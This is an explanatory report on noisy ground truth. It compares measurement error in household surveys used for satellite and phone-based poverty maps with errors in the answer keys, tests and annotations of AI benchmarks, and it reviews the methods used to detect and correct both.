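# Noisy Ground Truth in Poverty Mapping and AI Evaluation: Measurement Error, Its Corrections and Their Limits

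## Poverty maps, AI benchmarks and the labels both rely on

Ground truth is noisy when the recorded values used to train and test a model are themselves partly wrong. Both poverty mapping and AI evaluation have this problem. Poverty researchers estimate living standards village by village from satellite images or phone records, and they check the estimates mostly against household surveys, which are sparse and contain mistakes. AI evaluators compare a model's answers with a written answer key, a human annotator's opinion or a second AI model's judgment. Development economists have spent decades studying the damage done by bad survey data, and some of their remedies may also suit AI evaluation.

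This report uses three terms throughout. A *reference label* is the recorded value that a model's output has to match, even if that value is wrong. A *trusted label* is a more accurate but more expensive value, collected for a small sample to check or correct the other labels. Trusted labels can also be wrong, but less often. A *proxy* is a quantity measured in place of the one of interest. For example, a survey may record whether a family has a television and a cement floor instead of measuring what the family has to live on.

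### Two survey programmes

In official statistics, a household usually counts as poor when its income or consumption is below a fixed line. The simplest poverty figure, the headcount index, is the share of such households: P₀ = (1/N) Σ I(yᵢ < z), where N is the number of households, yᵢ is the income or consumption of household i, z is the poverty line, and I equals 1 when yᵢ < z and 0 otherwise. The hard part is measuring yᵢ, because someone has to visit the household to do it.

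Two international survey programmes supply most of the labels for the maps discussed here. *Using satellite imagery to understand and promote sustainable development* (Burke, Driscoll and colleagues, 2020) explains that both sample in two stages. Survey staff first draw a few hundred to a few thousand "clusters", each about the size of a village or neighbourhood, with more populous clusters more likely to be chosen. They then pick households at random within each cluster, typically 10 to 20. A survey costs $1.5–2 million and gives a reliable figure for a country and sometimes for a region. For a single village, the reference label is the average of a dozen or so households.

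The Living Standards Measurement Study (LSMS), which the World Bank runs with national statistical offices, measures consumption. Interviewers go through a long list of foods and goods and ask what the household ate and spent. On its *Living Standards Measurement Study* page, the World Bank calls consumption "the prevailing measure of welfare" in many poorer countries but acknowledges that it is difficult to collect. For example, people report food in cups and pieces, and the size of a cup varies by region.

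The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) avoid the difficulty by measuring possessions and living conditions instead. Interviewers note whether the household owns a television or a car, what the floor is made of, where the water comes from and what sort of toilet there is. According to the DHS Program's *wealth index* page, statisticians then run a principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the answers that varies most from household to household. This sum gives each household a single score. The scores have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so they rank households against others in the same survey but cannot show who is below a poverty line. But the interviewer can see much of the evidence from the doorway, and many economists think that assets reflect a family's long-run position better than one week's spending does.

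The DHS is the larger source, and its future is in doubt. It ran more than 450 surveys in over 90 countries from 1984 until the US funding cuts of January 2025 ended the programme, according to Abdel Ghany's *Written evidence* to a UK parliamentary committee (2026). Emergency grants keep the archive open until June 2028 and pay to complete interrupted surveys in fewer than 15 countries. In other countries, mapmakers may have to train their models on ageing labels.

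### Making a poverty map

Poverty maps estimate wealth in places that household surveys miss. Nigeria's most recent Demographic and Health Survey (DHS), for example, reached households in only 13.8% of the country's wards, its smallest administrative units. To make a map, researchers take the average wealth of each surveyed place and train a model to predict it from data that exist for every place, such as satellite images or records of phone traffic. They then apply the model to the places without a survey. Small-area estimation, an older family of methods, does something similar with census records instead of images.

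To test the model, the mapmaker holds back some surveyed places during training and compares predictions with survey figures there. The usual score is R², the share of variation explained:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here ŷᵢ is the prediction for place i, yᵢ is the survey figure for that place and ȳ is the average of the survey figures. The formula does not include the place's true wealth.

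Poverty maps based on phone records came first. For *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata*, Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On (2015) telephoned 856 subscribers of Rwanda's largest network, asked about their assets and housing, and obtained permission to link the answers to their call records. A model trained on this data predicted wealth from calling patterns with a correlation of 0.68. The researchers then applied it to the network's other 1.5 million subscribers. Averaged over Rwanda's 30 districts, the predictions correlated at 0.92 with a government Demographic and Health Survey (DHS) of 12,792 households. The phone survey cost $12,000 and took four weeks. The method's attraction was that it could map wealth in fine detail, down to Rwanda's 2,148 "cells" and below, but the researchers said they could not verify the map directly at that scale because no other data set was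 fine enough.

A year later Jean, Burke and colleagues (2016), in *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty*, did it from space, for five African countries. Their obstacle was the shortage of labels, since a survey covers hundreds of places and an image-recognition network needs vastly more examples than that. So they trained in three steps:

1. They started from a network that had already learned to sort ordinary photographs into 1,000 categories, and so could pick out edges and corners.
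2. They retrained it to predict, from a daytime satellite image, how brightly the same place shines at night. Night lights are a poor proxy for wealth but they exist for the whole globe.
3. They took the image features that the network had learned and fitted a simple regression from these to the survey figures.

Models trained separately for each country explained 37–55% of the variation in consumption (LSMS) and 55–75% of the variation in asset wealth (DHS). To compare the two outcomes within one survey, the team built an asset index from Uganda's LSMS. The results suggested that the gap probably arises because assets are easier to predict from the air than consumption, so it does not mean that the asset maps are better maps of poverty.

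Night lights alone did worse, particularly among the poor, whose villages are nearly all dark. Below the international poverty line of the time, the daytime method beat night lights in 81.3% of repeated trials, by an average of 0.04 in R². A decade later, *Poverty Mapping* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a long review of the field, misreported this result as daytime imagery being "81.3% more accurate", confusing the share of trials won with the gain in accuracy.

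Chi, Fang and colleagues (2021) extended this approach in *Micro-Estimates of Wealth for all Low- and Middle-Income Countries*. They trained on DHS data from 1.46 million households in 66,819 villages across 56 countries, added phone-network and Facebook connectivity data to the images, and estimated wealth for 19.1 million grid cells, each 2.4 km across, in 135 countries. The governments of Nigeria and Togo have used the results to decide where to send aid. The team also checked the map against data not used in training. Across 979 census units in 15 countries, it explained 72% of the variation in wealth. Against a separate Nigerian survey, it explained 50% of the variation between grid cells, but 71% once the team had averaged both map and survey over local government areas. Since the map and the households were the same in both comparisons, part of the improvement presumably comes from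 errors that cancel in the averaging, but it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether those errors were in the map or in the survey.

Both Chi and colleagues and Blumenstock and colleagues put "ground truth" in quotation marks. Tan and colleagues review the methods that have followed. They define poverty mapping as inference from survey or census data and imperfect proxies, and expect maps to complement conventional poverty statistics rather than replace them.

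### How an AI benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items for AI models. In the Formal Fallacies task, for instance, each item is an argument, and the model has to decide whether it is logically valid. Someone has written down the right answer to every item, and these answers form the key. A program compares the model's answers with the key, and the score is the proportion that match.

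This works well for multiple-choice questions and short answers, but badly for an essay, a medical consultation or a refusal to help with something dangerous, where many different responses would be acceptable. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) therefore treats the ["ground truth" part of a test set as optional]. Without an answer key, human annotators can mark each response against a rubric, a list of what a good response should contain. Expert annotators are slow and expensive, as a report by the research organisation RAND notes, so evaluators increasingly have another AI model, the *judge*, apply the rubric instead.

 

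It is hard to avoid using a language model as a judge even for simple questions, because two answers can mean the same thing in different words and the best automatic tools for recognising that are language models, the same kind of system being tested. According to RAND, these judges' verdicts also differ from expert opinion, above all in specialised scientific and safety-critical subjects. The usual safeguard is to check them against a sample of human verdicts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to do this with a representative sample in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It also warns that evaluators who automate may favour whatever a machine can score easily, and so measure a proxy instead of the ability they meant to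 measure.

### Where the two match, and where they do not

| Role | Poverty mapping | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of interest | A household's standard of living | A model's ability or behaviour |
| Reference label | Survey figure for a village | Answer key, or an annotator's label |
| Cheap prediction with wide coverage | Satellite or phone prediction | Judge's verdict |
| Trusted label | Census | Expert re-labelling |

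The comparison in the last row is the loosest. A census is trusted because it reaches every household, which removes sampling error, but it does not examine each household more closely. *Poverty Mapping*, a World Bank guide by Ziulu, Meckler and colleagues (2022), points out that censuses rarely have good information on income or consumption. A census can therefore expose a survey's sampling noise while leaving open whether assets were a good proxy. Expert re-labelling, by contrast, covers few items but examines each with care.

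AI evaluation also has two models, the chatbot and the judge that grades its replies, where poverty mapping has one. When an evaluator wants to know how many of a chatbot's 100,000 replies were acceptable but can have people read only 500, the judge resembles the satellite model. When the evaluator scores the chatbot against an answer key, the chatbot corresponds to the satellite model and the key to the survey.

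Poverty surveys and AI benchmarks also differ in how they are sampled. Survey statisticians draw villages at random from a known population, so they can calculate how far off a sample is likely to be. Benchmark developers don't draw their items from a list of all possible questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates accuracy on the items in a benchmark from accuracy over the wider universe of similar questions. In its tests of 22 language models, some pairs differed significantly on the benchmark's own items but not over the wider universe.

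Finally, what a household consumed last week is a fact, even if it was recorded incorrectly, but experts who re-label a chatbot's reply may still disagree about whether it was harmful, because that is partly a matter of judgement. Mathematics items are at the opposite extreme, since a proof can establish the correct answer with more certainty than any interview can establish what a household spent on food.

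### Three questions that need different corrections

People use the same noisy labels to estimate a model's accuracy, the average or rate in a population, and the size of an effect or difference. A map or a judge can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Suppose that the true wealth of villages, on a scale from 0 to 100, averages 50 with a standard deviation of 15. One map pulls every village 30% of the way towards the average, so that a village at 30 appears at 36 and a village at 80 appears at 71. Another map adds 5 points to every village. The two maps are almost equally accurate, with an R² against true wealth of 0.91 for the shrunken map and 0.89 for the shifted one. The shrunken map gets the average right, while the shifted map overstates it by 5 points. But if an aid programme raises wealth by 10 points in some villages, the shifted map shows the full 10-point gain and the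 shrunken map shows a gain of only 7.

This kind of shrinkage is normal, because a model that minimises its average error keeps its predictions away from the extremes. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) shows how this affects a randomised trial. If predictions follow Ŷ = kY + m + e, where k is between 0 and 1 and the error e has mean zero and is unrelated to the treatment, then the estimated effect is on average k times the true one, even when R² is high.

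Rates can be wrong even when averages are right. If village wealth in the example follows a bell curve, about 9% of villages are truly below 30. The shrunken map gets the average exactly right but puts only about 3% of villages below 30, so a government that used it to count very poor villages would miss two in three.

In AI evaluation, the accuracy question and the average question partly merge, because a model's benchmark score is itself an average, the share of items it got right. They separate again when a judge marks the answers. If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, a model that is right 60% of the time scores 62%, which makes the judge look very good. But a model that is right 80% of the time scores 76%. The measured gap between the models is 14 points instead of 20, the same 30% loss as on the shrunken map.

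## Where errors in survey and administrative data come from

The maps and judges in these examples had errors of known size, but an evaluator working with a real poverty label has to find the errors first. The evaluator can follow one village's figure from the interview to the published file, asking at each step what could have gone wrong and by how much. Development economists have estimated the error at most steps, though some of these estimates come from a single experiment in one country.

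### What households report

When people are asked what they ate last week, they forget some things and include others from the week before, an error survey researchers call *telescoping*. When there are too many purchases to remember, they use a rule of thumb to estimate the total instead of counting. The person who answers for the household also often doesn't know what other members bought while they were out.

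Beegle, De Weerdt and colleagues (2011), in *Methods of Household Consumption Measurement through Surveys*, tested how much the choice of questionnaire matters. Over twelve months in 2007 and 2008, they randomly assigned one of eight questionnaires to each of about 4,000 households in seven Tanzanian districts, with three households per questionnaire in each of 168 villages and urban neighbourhoods. Every interviewer used all eight equally often, so a careless interviewer would affect all eight designs, not just one. Five questionnaires relied on recall, with food lists of different lengths and different recall periods, and one of these asked about a "usual" month instead of a real one. Two others asked the household to keep a single diary for 14 days.

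The remaining design was the benchmark. Every adult kept a personal diary, a local assistant visited daily and an interviewer every other day, and the interviewers cross-checked the diaries to avoid counting the same item twice. Nobody knows what these households actually consumed, so the personal diary is a trusted label by assumption. The assumption has some support, since people recorded as much in the second week as in the first, which suggests they did not tire of keeping the diary. But this design costs roughly six to ten times as much per household as a recall interview, which makes it too expensive for most large surveys.

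| Questionnaire | Consumption below benchmark | Measured poverty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personal diary, frequent visits (benchmark) | – | 47.5% |
| 7-day recall, 58 foods | 4% | 54.9% |
| 7-day recall, 17 main foods, scaled up | 7% | 55.1% |
| Household diary, few visits | 14% | 55.6% |
| Household diary, frequent visits | 17% | 59.5% |
| 14-day recall, 58 foods | 16% | 62.8% |
| "Usual month" recall, 58 foods | 21% | 64.6% |
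| 7-day recall, 11 broad food categories | 28% | 66.8% |

The shortfalls are differences in logarithms, so the largest, 28%, is closer to 25% as an ordinary percentage. The poverty rates use a line of $1.25 per person per day, and each has a standard error of about 3 points. Chance could therefore explain a gap of 7 or 8 points from the benchmark, but not the 19-point gap for the list of 11 categories. That list saved interviewers about seven minutes per household.

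The 7-day recall with 58 foods looks the most accurate of the affordable designs, partly because two errors happened to cancel. In the World Bank's *Decomposing response error to improve consumption survey design*, Jed Friedman, one of the team, reports that households on 7-day recall left foods out more often than households on 14-day recall, but overstated the value of most foods they did report. These errors might not cancel in a country with a different diet.

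The shortfall also varied by household. Each additional adult widened it by about 12 points on 14-day recall and 10 points on 7-day recall. Household diaries with few interviewer visits recorded 29% less than personal diaries in urban areas, where people buy bus fares, phone credit and lunches that the diary-keeper at home never sees. There was no significant difference in rural areas. For these same household diaries, the shortfall was 25% in households where no adult could read and 11% in the rest.

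The urban gap is the most worrying of these for a mapmaker, because Beegle and colleagues found that it changed the ranking of households as well as the level. The household diary with few visits ranked urban households 8 or 9 percentiles lower than the benchmark did. A model trained on such data would overestimate poverty in towns. Otherwise the rankings changed little, and most designs identified the same sorts of household as poor even when they produced different counts of poor households.

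Surveys elsewhere show similar effects. In an earlier study from El Salvador that Beegle and colleagues review, a longer, more detailed questionnaire raised average measured consumption by 31%. Rwanda's national survey uses both two-week recall and repeated visits, and Haughton (2022) reports that recall gives substantially lower consumption and so a higher poverty rate. De Weerdt, Gibson and Beegle (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Experimenting with Survey Methods?*, conclude that survey design can change how countries rank by poverty. This is a problem for any consumption map trained on data from several countries.

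*Measuring Poverty in Tanzania* (Amankwah, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) reports a newer experiment that compared a 14-day diary with two versions of 7-day recall in a nationally representative sample. The diary recorded significantly less consumption than recall, but the poverty rates hardly differed. These results are close to those from 2007–08, when household diaries also recorded less than 7-day recall, and the poverty rates from the two better 7-day lists and the household diary with few visits were within a percentage point of each other. The big differences in 2007–08 came from the supervised personal diary at one end and the cruder recall questions at the other.

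### Whether rich and poor households misreport alike

If everyone under-reported by the same proportion, a single multiplier would correct the data. In *What Does Variation in Survey Design Reveal*, Gibson, Beegle and colleagues (2013) used the Tanzanian data to test whether the errors depended on the household's true consumption. They averaged the logarithm of consumption over the three households per design in each village. For each of the seven ordinary designs, they regressed these village averages on those from the personal diaries. A slope of 1 would mean that the error was unrelated to true consumption. The slopes ranged from 0.42, for the household diary with few visits, to 0.66, for the "usual month". These slopes suggest that where true consumption was 10% higher, measured consumption was only about 4 to 7% higher. Economists call this pattern, in which high values are understated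 and low values overstated, *mean-reverting error*.

Each design surveyed only three households per village, though, and a different three each time. Even two perfect questionnaires would have produced village averages that differed by chance, and the slope between them would have been below 1. Some of the drop must therefore come from sampling noise in the benchmark. That noise is the same for all seven comparisons, so it cannot explain the difference between 0.42 and 0.66, but it makes the slopes a poor guide to how strong the mean reversion is.

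A test on individual households avoids this problem. Richer households spend a smaller share of their budget on food, and a *food Engel curve* measures how fast the share falls. In the personal-diary data, the coefficient on log consumption per person was −0.056. Three of the other designs gave significantly steeper curves, with coefficients from −0.084 to −0.100. Gibson and colleagues then simulated data with different kinds of error to see which could steepen the curve that much. Random errors and errors that grew with household size could not. Errors linked to true consumption could, if the link was stronger for food. When reported food consumption rose by only about 7% for every 10% rise in the true figure, and other consumption was nearly accurate, the simulated coefficient was −0.082. In the version published in 2015, they add that the mean reversion was strongest for food and for rural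 households.

In the original experiment, however, households with few assets fell further short of the benchmark than households with many on all five recall questionnaires, which would exaggerate inequality instead of hiding it. Household diaries tended to show the opposite pattern. Assets are only a stand-in for consumption, so this does not refute Gibson and colleagues, but the case for mean reversion is stronger for household diaries than for recall. This matters because mean-reverting errors, unlike purely random ones, can understate an aid programme's effect, as the shrunken map did.

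### Who asks, and how

Surveys of possessions, such as the DHS, depend less on memory, but two interviewers can still record different answers from the same household. Dillon, Karlan and Udry (2026), in *Bounding Interviewer Effects*, measured this disagreement in nine surveys by Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that normally sends a different interviewer back to a random tenth of households to repeat a few questions whose answers should not have changed. On average, the second interviewer counted half a person more per household in the Philippines and half a person fewer in Mali.

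Dillon and colleagues use such disagreements to estimate *reliability*, the share of a measure's variance that reflects real differences between households. For asset indices collected face to face, reliability was 0.70 if the second interview is assumed to be much more accurate than the first, and 0.91 if both are assumed to be equally accurate. They used raw data, before the usual checks and corrections, so a finished survey should be somewhat more reliable. In most of their tests, the errors did not behave like random noise, and interviewing more households would not remove the bias that such errors cause.

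In a simpler calculation, the reliability of asset indices was 0.68 in face-to-face surveys and 0.34 in telephone surveys. This matters for poverty maps based on phone records, because Blumenstock and colleagues collected their Rwandan labels by telephone. But households were not randomly assigned to a phone call or a visit, and the two sets of surveys covered partly different countries. The evidence on other questions is inconsistent. Dillon and colleagues report in their abstract that reliability across all outcomes was 18% lower by phone, but in their results they find no significant difference.

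### How few households stand for a village

Even if every household answered perfectly, a village's label would still be an average over a small part of the village. A DHS cluster typically contains 100 to 300 households, of which interviewers visit 20 to 30 (Burgert, Colston and colleagues, 2013, *Geographic Displacement Procedure and Georeferenced Data Release Policy*). Tanzania's 2015–16 DHS covered 12,563 households in 608 clusters, or about 21 per cluster. *Leveraging ChatGPT's Multimodal Vision Capabilities to Rank Satellite Images by Poverty Level* (2025) uses these data as its reference labels but treats them as an approximation of living standards rather than objective truth.

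Averages from small household samples can be inaccurate because households in the same village can differ widely. Burke and colleagues note that the standard deviation of an economic outcome within one village can exceed the village average. If the two are equal, the average of 15 randomly chosen households has a standard error of 1/√15, or 26% of the true average, so roughly one such label in three would be off by more than a quarter. Poverty rates estimated from small samples are also imprecise. If 40% of a village is poor, a sample of 20 households will usually show a rate between 20% and 60%.

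This error does not bias the estimate, and visiting 60 households instead of 15 would halve it. The extra interviews would not reduce the error from a questionnaire that misses a fifth of consumption.

### Where the file puts the village

The DHS moves its villages on purpose. A precise location could identify people who have answered questions about HIV or family planning, so the survey programme publishes a false one. Burgert and colleagues describe the procedure:

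1. Staff replace the separate households of a cluster with a single point at its centre.
2. A program picks a random direction, and a random distance of up to 2 km for an urban cluster or 5 km for a rural one. For one rural cluster in a hundred, the limit is 10 km.
3. If the new point falls outside the survey region, or in some surveys outside a smaller district, the program draws again.

Across 40 surveys, the average shift in a cluster's recorded location was 0.96 km in towns and 2.45 km in the countryside. The shift doesn't change the survey's national and regional averages, but it causes an error when a mapmaker pairs a cluster's label with a satellite image, since the image may show somewhere else. The grid cells in the global wealth map by Chi and colleagues are 2.4 km across, and a random shift of up to 5 km puts about three in four rural clusters in the wrong cell.

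The displacement of survey locations is hard to undo, even when the rule behind it is known. Pettersson and Daoud (2025), in *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping*, used about 16,600 clusters from 37 surveys in sub-Saharan Africa. They tried spreading each label over all the known settlements where the cluster might have been, but R² fell from 0.55 with the published locations to 0.47. They attribute the drop to an incomplete list of settlements and to ignoring population, which matters because the DHS is more likely to sample larger places.

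Their formula may also have made the results worse. It treats every point within the circle as equally likely, but the DHS draws the displacement distance uniformly, which puts more clusters near their true locations. About half of rural clusters lie within 2.5 km of their published point, whereas the formula implies a quarter, so it gave too much weight to distant settlements. Another method, which kept the published point and let the model also consider nearby settlements, reached an R² of 0.57, slightly better than using the published locations alone.

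### Assets instead of consumption

Even a perfectly accurate asset index would not measure consumption or income, because a family can keep its cement floor and television through a year when it has little to eat.

Mexico offers an unusually good place to measure the gap, because a very large survey of 5.8 million households in 2015 allowed the statistics office to estimate official poverty for each municipality. Newhouse, Merfeld and colleagues, in *How data integration can improve socioeconomic measurement*, compared several cheaper measures with these official figures:

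| Measure | Correlation with official municipal poverty |
|---|---|
| Asset index | 0.60 |
| 2014 household survey alone | 0.80 |
| 2014 survey combined with satellite and other geographic data | 0.86 |
| Estimates from the 2010 census | 0.90 |

With a correlation of 0.6, even a map that reproduced the asset index exactly would explain only 36% of the variation in official poverty. The thin household survey did much better, despite its sampling error, because it measured income directly. However, the comparison favoured the survey, since the statistics office also used the 2014 survey to calculate the official figures. Newhouse and colleagues do not specify which households the asset index covered, so some of the gap between the index and official poverty may be sampling noise. They add that wealth is a particularly weak guide to official poverty in rural areas and among the poorest, whom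 aid programmes most want to find.

Asset maps can be useful, since a government may care more about housing or long-run wealth than about this year's income. But a good score against assets is not evidence about consumption. Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, give this warning about their own map of 13,985 small divisions in Sri Lanka, which they tested against an asset index from the census.

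### Official records

Mapmakers also use official government statistics as labels or inputs, and these can disagree with surveys. Burke and colleagues compared average maize yields by province or state in three African countries, using official statistics and LSMS household surveys. The official yields were systematically higher. The two sources also barely agreed on which areas had good harvests, with the highest correlation, in Ethiopia, at 0.39.

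The comparison cannot show which source was wrong, and probably both were. Farmers misjudge their harvests, and the surveys cover only some farmers. A World Bank review that Burke and colleagues cite found that the ministries' agricultural officers commonly estimate yields by eye or from their desks. A model could therefore score badly against either source and still estimate actual yields reasonably well.

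Official data can also be out of date. When Burke and colleagues wrote in 2020, 53 countries had gone more than 15 years without an agricultural census, and 17 had apparently gone as long without a population census. In half of African countries, at least six and a half years passed between national surveys of living standards. An old census misses new settlements and people who have moved, so judging its accuracy requires some idea of how much has changed since, as well as its age. In Mexico, five-year-old census estimates tracked official poverty better than a recent survey combined with satellite data, but Newhouse and colleagues suspect that the result would reverse where the geography of poverty is changing faster.

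Phone records are up to date, but they leave out everyone without a phone. Records from a single company, such as those behind the Rwandan map by Blumenstock and colleagues, also leave out its competitors' customers. Including more subscribers would reduce random error, but the averages would still describe only phone users.

The bias is likely to be worst where phones are rarest. Suppose that 90% of people in one village have phones and their average wealth is 60, while the other 10% average 30. The village average is 57. In a poorer village, only 30% have phones and their average wealth is 50, while the other 70% average 20, so the village average is 29. The real gap is 28 points, but a map built from perfect measurements of phone users alone would show a gap of 10.

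The Rwandan map's close match with the DHS across districts suggests that it ranks the districts correctly, but is weaker evidence about the size of the differences between them, because a correlation can stay high even if the map shrinks all of those differences. Satellite images include the homes of people without phones, which is one reason to combine the images with phone data, as Algama and colleagues did in Sri Lanka.

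## Where errors in AI benchmark labels come from

An evaluator can trace the labels in an AI benchmark from the person who wrote the question to the program that marks the answer, much as one traces a village's poverty figure. In 2025 and 2026, auditors rechecked several of the best-known benchmarks and found faults in more than a quarter of the items in some of them.

### Wrong answer keys

Northcutt and colleagues found label errors across ten popular test sets in 2021, as Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) recount in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. MMLU, a widely known language benchmark, is a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors.

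Some harder benchmarks have had much higher error rates. FrontierMath consists of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after human review, it reissued the benchmark with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, according to the changelog on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) page. Together these make up 42% of the original 350. The research-level tier had 19 faulty problems out of 50, a rate no higher than in the rest of the benchmark. Scores rose after the corrections, but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts.

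Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields, also contains many errors. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba had outside experts judge each question, answer and worked solution. Several AI models also tried each question eight times, and in-house reviewers then weighed all the evidence. They passed only 668 questions (27%) as released. For another 1,143 (46%), two expert teams separately proposed repairs and a further group decided the final version. The remaining 689 are labelled "uncertain" because the reviewers could not determine whether they were sound.

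Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items where the original question or answer was wrong. Some of this gain may be circular, because the reviewers could see the AI models' answers when they decided and may have moved some answers towards those that strong models tend to produce.

Hard benchmarks are often built from items that models fail, which is one reason they have high error rates. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 labels are wrong, and that a good model gets 90% of the correctly labelled items right but never matches a wrong label. It will fail 950 correctly labelled items and all 500 mislabelled ones. A "hard" benchmark built from these failures will have wrong labels on about a third of its items. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines this effect in image benchmarks. In ImageNet-Hard, human checks of a sample put the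 share of wrong labels at 41% among images from sources other than the original ImageNet.

Copying also introduces errors into answer keys, as it does into survey data. Truong and colleagues describe a Thai exam in which scanning software misread the numeral seven as three, and MMLU questions that lost their correct option when someone cut the choices from five to four. *Jais 3* adds that translation can change which answer is right.

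Sometimes the answer key is right but the program that marks the answers is wrong. Truong and colleagues had an AI model review the first 100 items of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then checked its findings by hand. About 30 items were invalid, nearly all because of the marking. In one, the program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". On a benchmark this easy, such errors can affect a model's ranking more than its ability does. An earlier revision of GSM8K found only about 5% of the questions invalid, yet the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after the repair.

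### Coding benchmarks

Coding benchmarks use tests instead of written answers and count a solution as correct if it passes them. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real software projects, each vetted by three engineers before release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), which is 16% of the benchmark even if the other 362 tasks have no faults. The most common fault was a test that required a detail the task had never mentioned, such as a particular function name.

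OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro, which it then audited. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents working under a researcher's supervision judged 27.4% of the 731 tasks broken, and a panel of five engineers per task judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the whole benchmark, which found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's figures are higher partly because they include tasks with tests so lenient that incomplete solutions pass. Excluding the tasks where that was the main fault lowers its figures to 23–25%.

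Repairing items is also risky. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) reviews an attempt to have AI models rewrite badly worded questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The share of items with two or more writing flaws fell from 97% to 64–68%, but 56–68% of the rewritten items had new flaws. Bad wording matters less than a wrong answer key, but it can affect rankings. In *BenchMarker* (2026), a study of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, some of the ten models tested moved by up to two places when badly written questions were removed.

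### Item response theory as an audit tool

Experts cannot recheck every question in a benchmark the size of MMLU, so auditors use statistics to decide which ones to check. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, models how the chance of a right answer depends on the test-taker's ability and on the question. Stronger test-takers do better on a sound question. If the strongest mostly get a question wrong while weak ones mostly get it right, the answer key is probably wrong.

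Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied this to 114 AI models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They used the four-parameter version of the theory, in which the chance that a model matches the key is

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1. The chance therefore starts near c for very weak models, which may only be guessing, and approaches d for very strong ones. The audit had four steps:

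1. Land and Bikel removed items on which every model gave the same answer, or on which the most common answer was tied or invalid. This left 19,164.
2. They estimated each model's ability from the 16,300 items on which stronger models clearly did better.
3. Holding the abilities fixed, they fitted each item's curve twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. With d = 1 the curve rises with ability, as it should. With d = 0 it falls.
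4. They compared how well the two curves fitted the models' actual answers and flagged the item if the falling curve fitted better.

The audit flagged 874 items. Land and Bikel checked them by having GPT-5.4 weigh several strong models' assessments of each item. Leaving aside questions with no single best answer, GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled. It judged 81% of all 874 to be either mislabelled or without a single best answer. It also found these faults in 3% of the unflagged items, which comes to roughly 550. If its judgments are right, the audit missed about four in ten of the faulty items.

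However, GPT-5.4's judgements are not independent of the method they are used to check. The method flags items on which strong models reject the key, and GPT-5.4 is itself a strong model summarising the opinions of other models. If they all choose the same plausible wrong answer, the method will flag a correct key and GPT-5.4 may well confirm the mistake. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flags as a list for people to review. AI reviewers can also accept wrong labels. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, they missed about a third of the wrong image labels that a human annotator found.

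Truong and colleagues provide better evidence for this kind of screening. They looked for items on which success correlated weakly or negatively with success on the rest of the benchmark, then had people review the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks. In the best case, the reviewers confirmed that 84% were faulty. The method assumes that a benchmark measures a single ability, so a sound question that needs an unusual skill can look faulty. It also requires many different models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations.

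Many of the errors that Land and Bikel found came from mechanical rules for producing labels. One benchmark's preferred answer to a question about Japanese business etiquette says that women are expected to lead meetings. Land and Bikel attribute this to an automatic judge's bias toward long answers. Other errors had passed unchanged from an older benchmark into newer ones that reused its questions.

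One reward model, a type of model trained to score other models' answers, may have trained on the benchmark's labels or on data derived from them. On the flagged items, it agreed with the faulty preference labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel could not inspect its training data to check.

### Careless annotators and questions without one answer

When a label is a person's opinion of a response, two annotators may differ because one was careless or because the question has no single correct answer. A majority vote among more annotators will remove most careless errors, but when there is no single correct answer, it only records which view was more common among the people hired.

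The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For *Can AI Validate Science?* (2025), pairs of annotators marked the claims in 30 scientific papers and the sentences that supported them. Kappa was 0.66 for the claims and 0.30 for the evidence. Evidence scored lower partly because several sentences can support the same claim, and the annotators had picked different valid ones. A benchmark that kept only one annotator's choice would count the other's as wrong.

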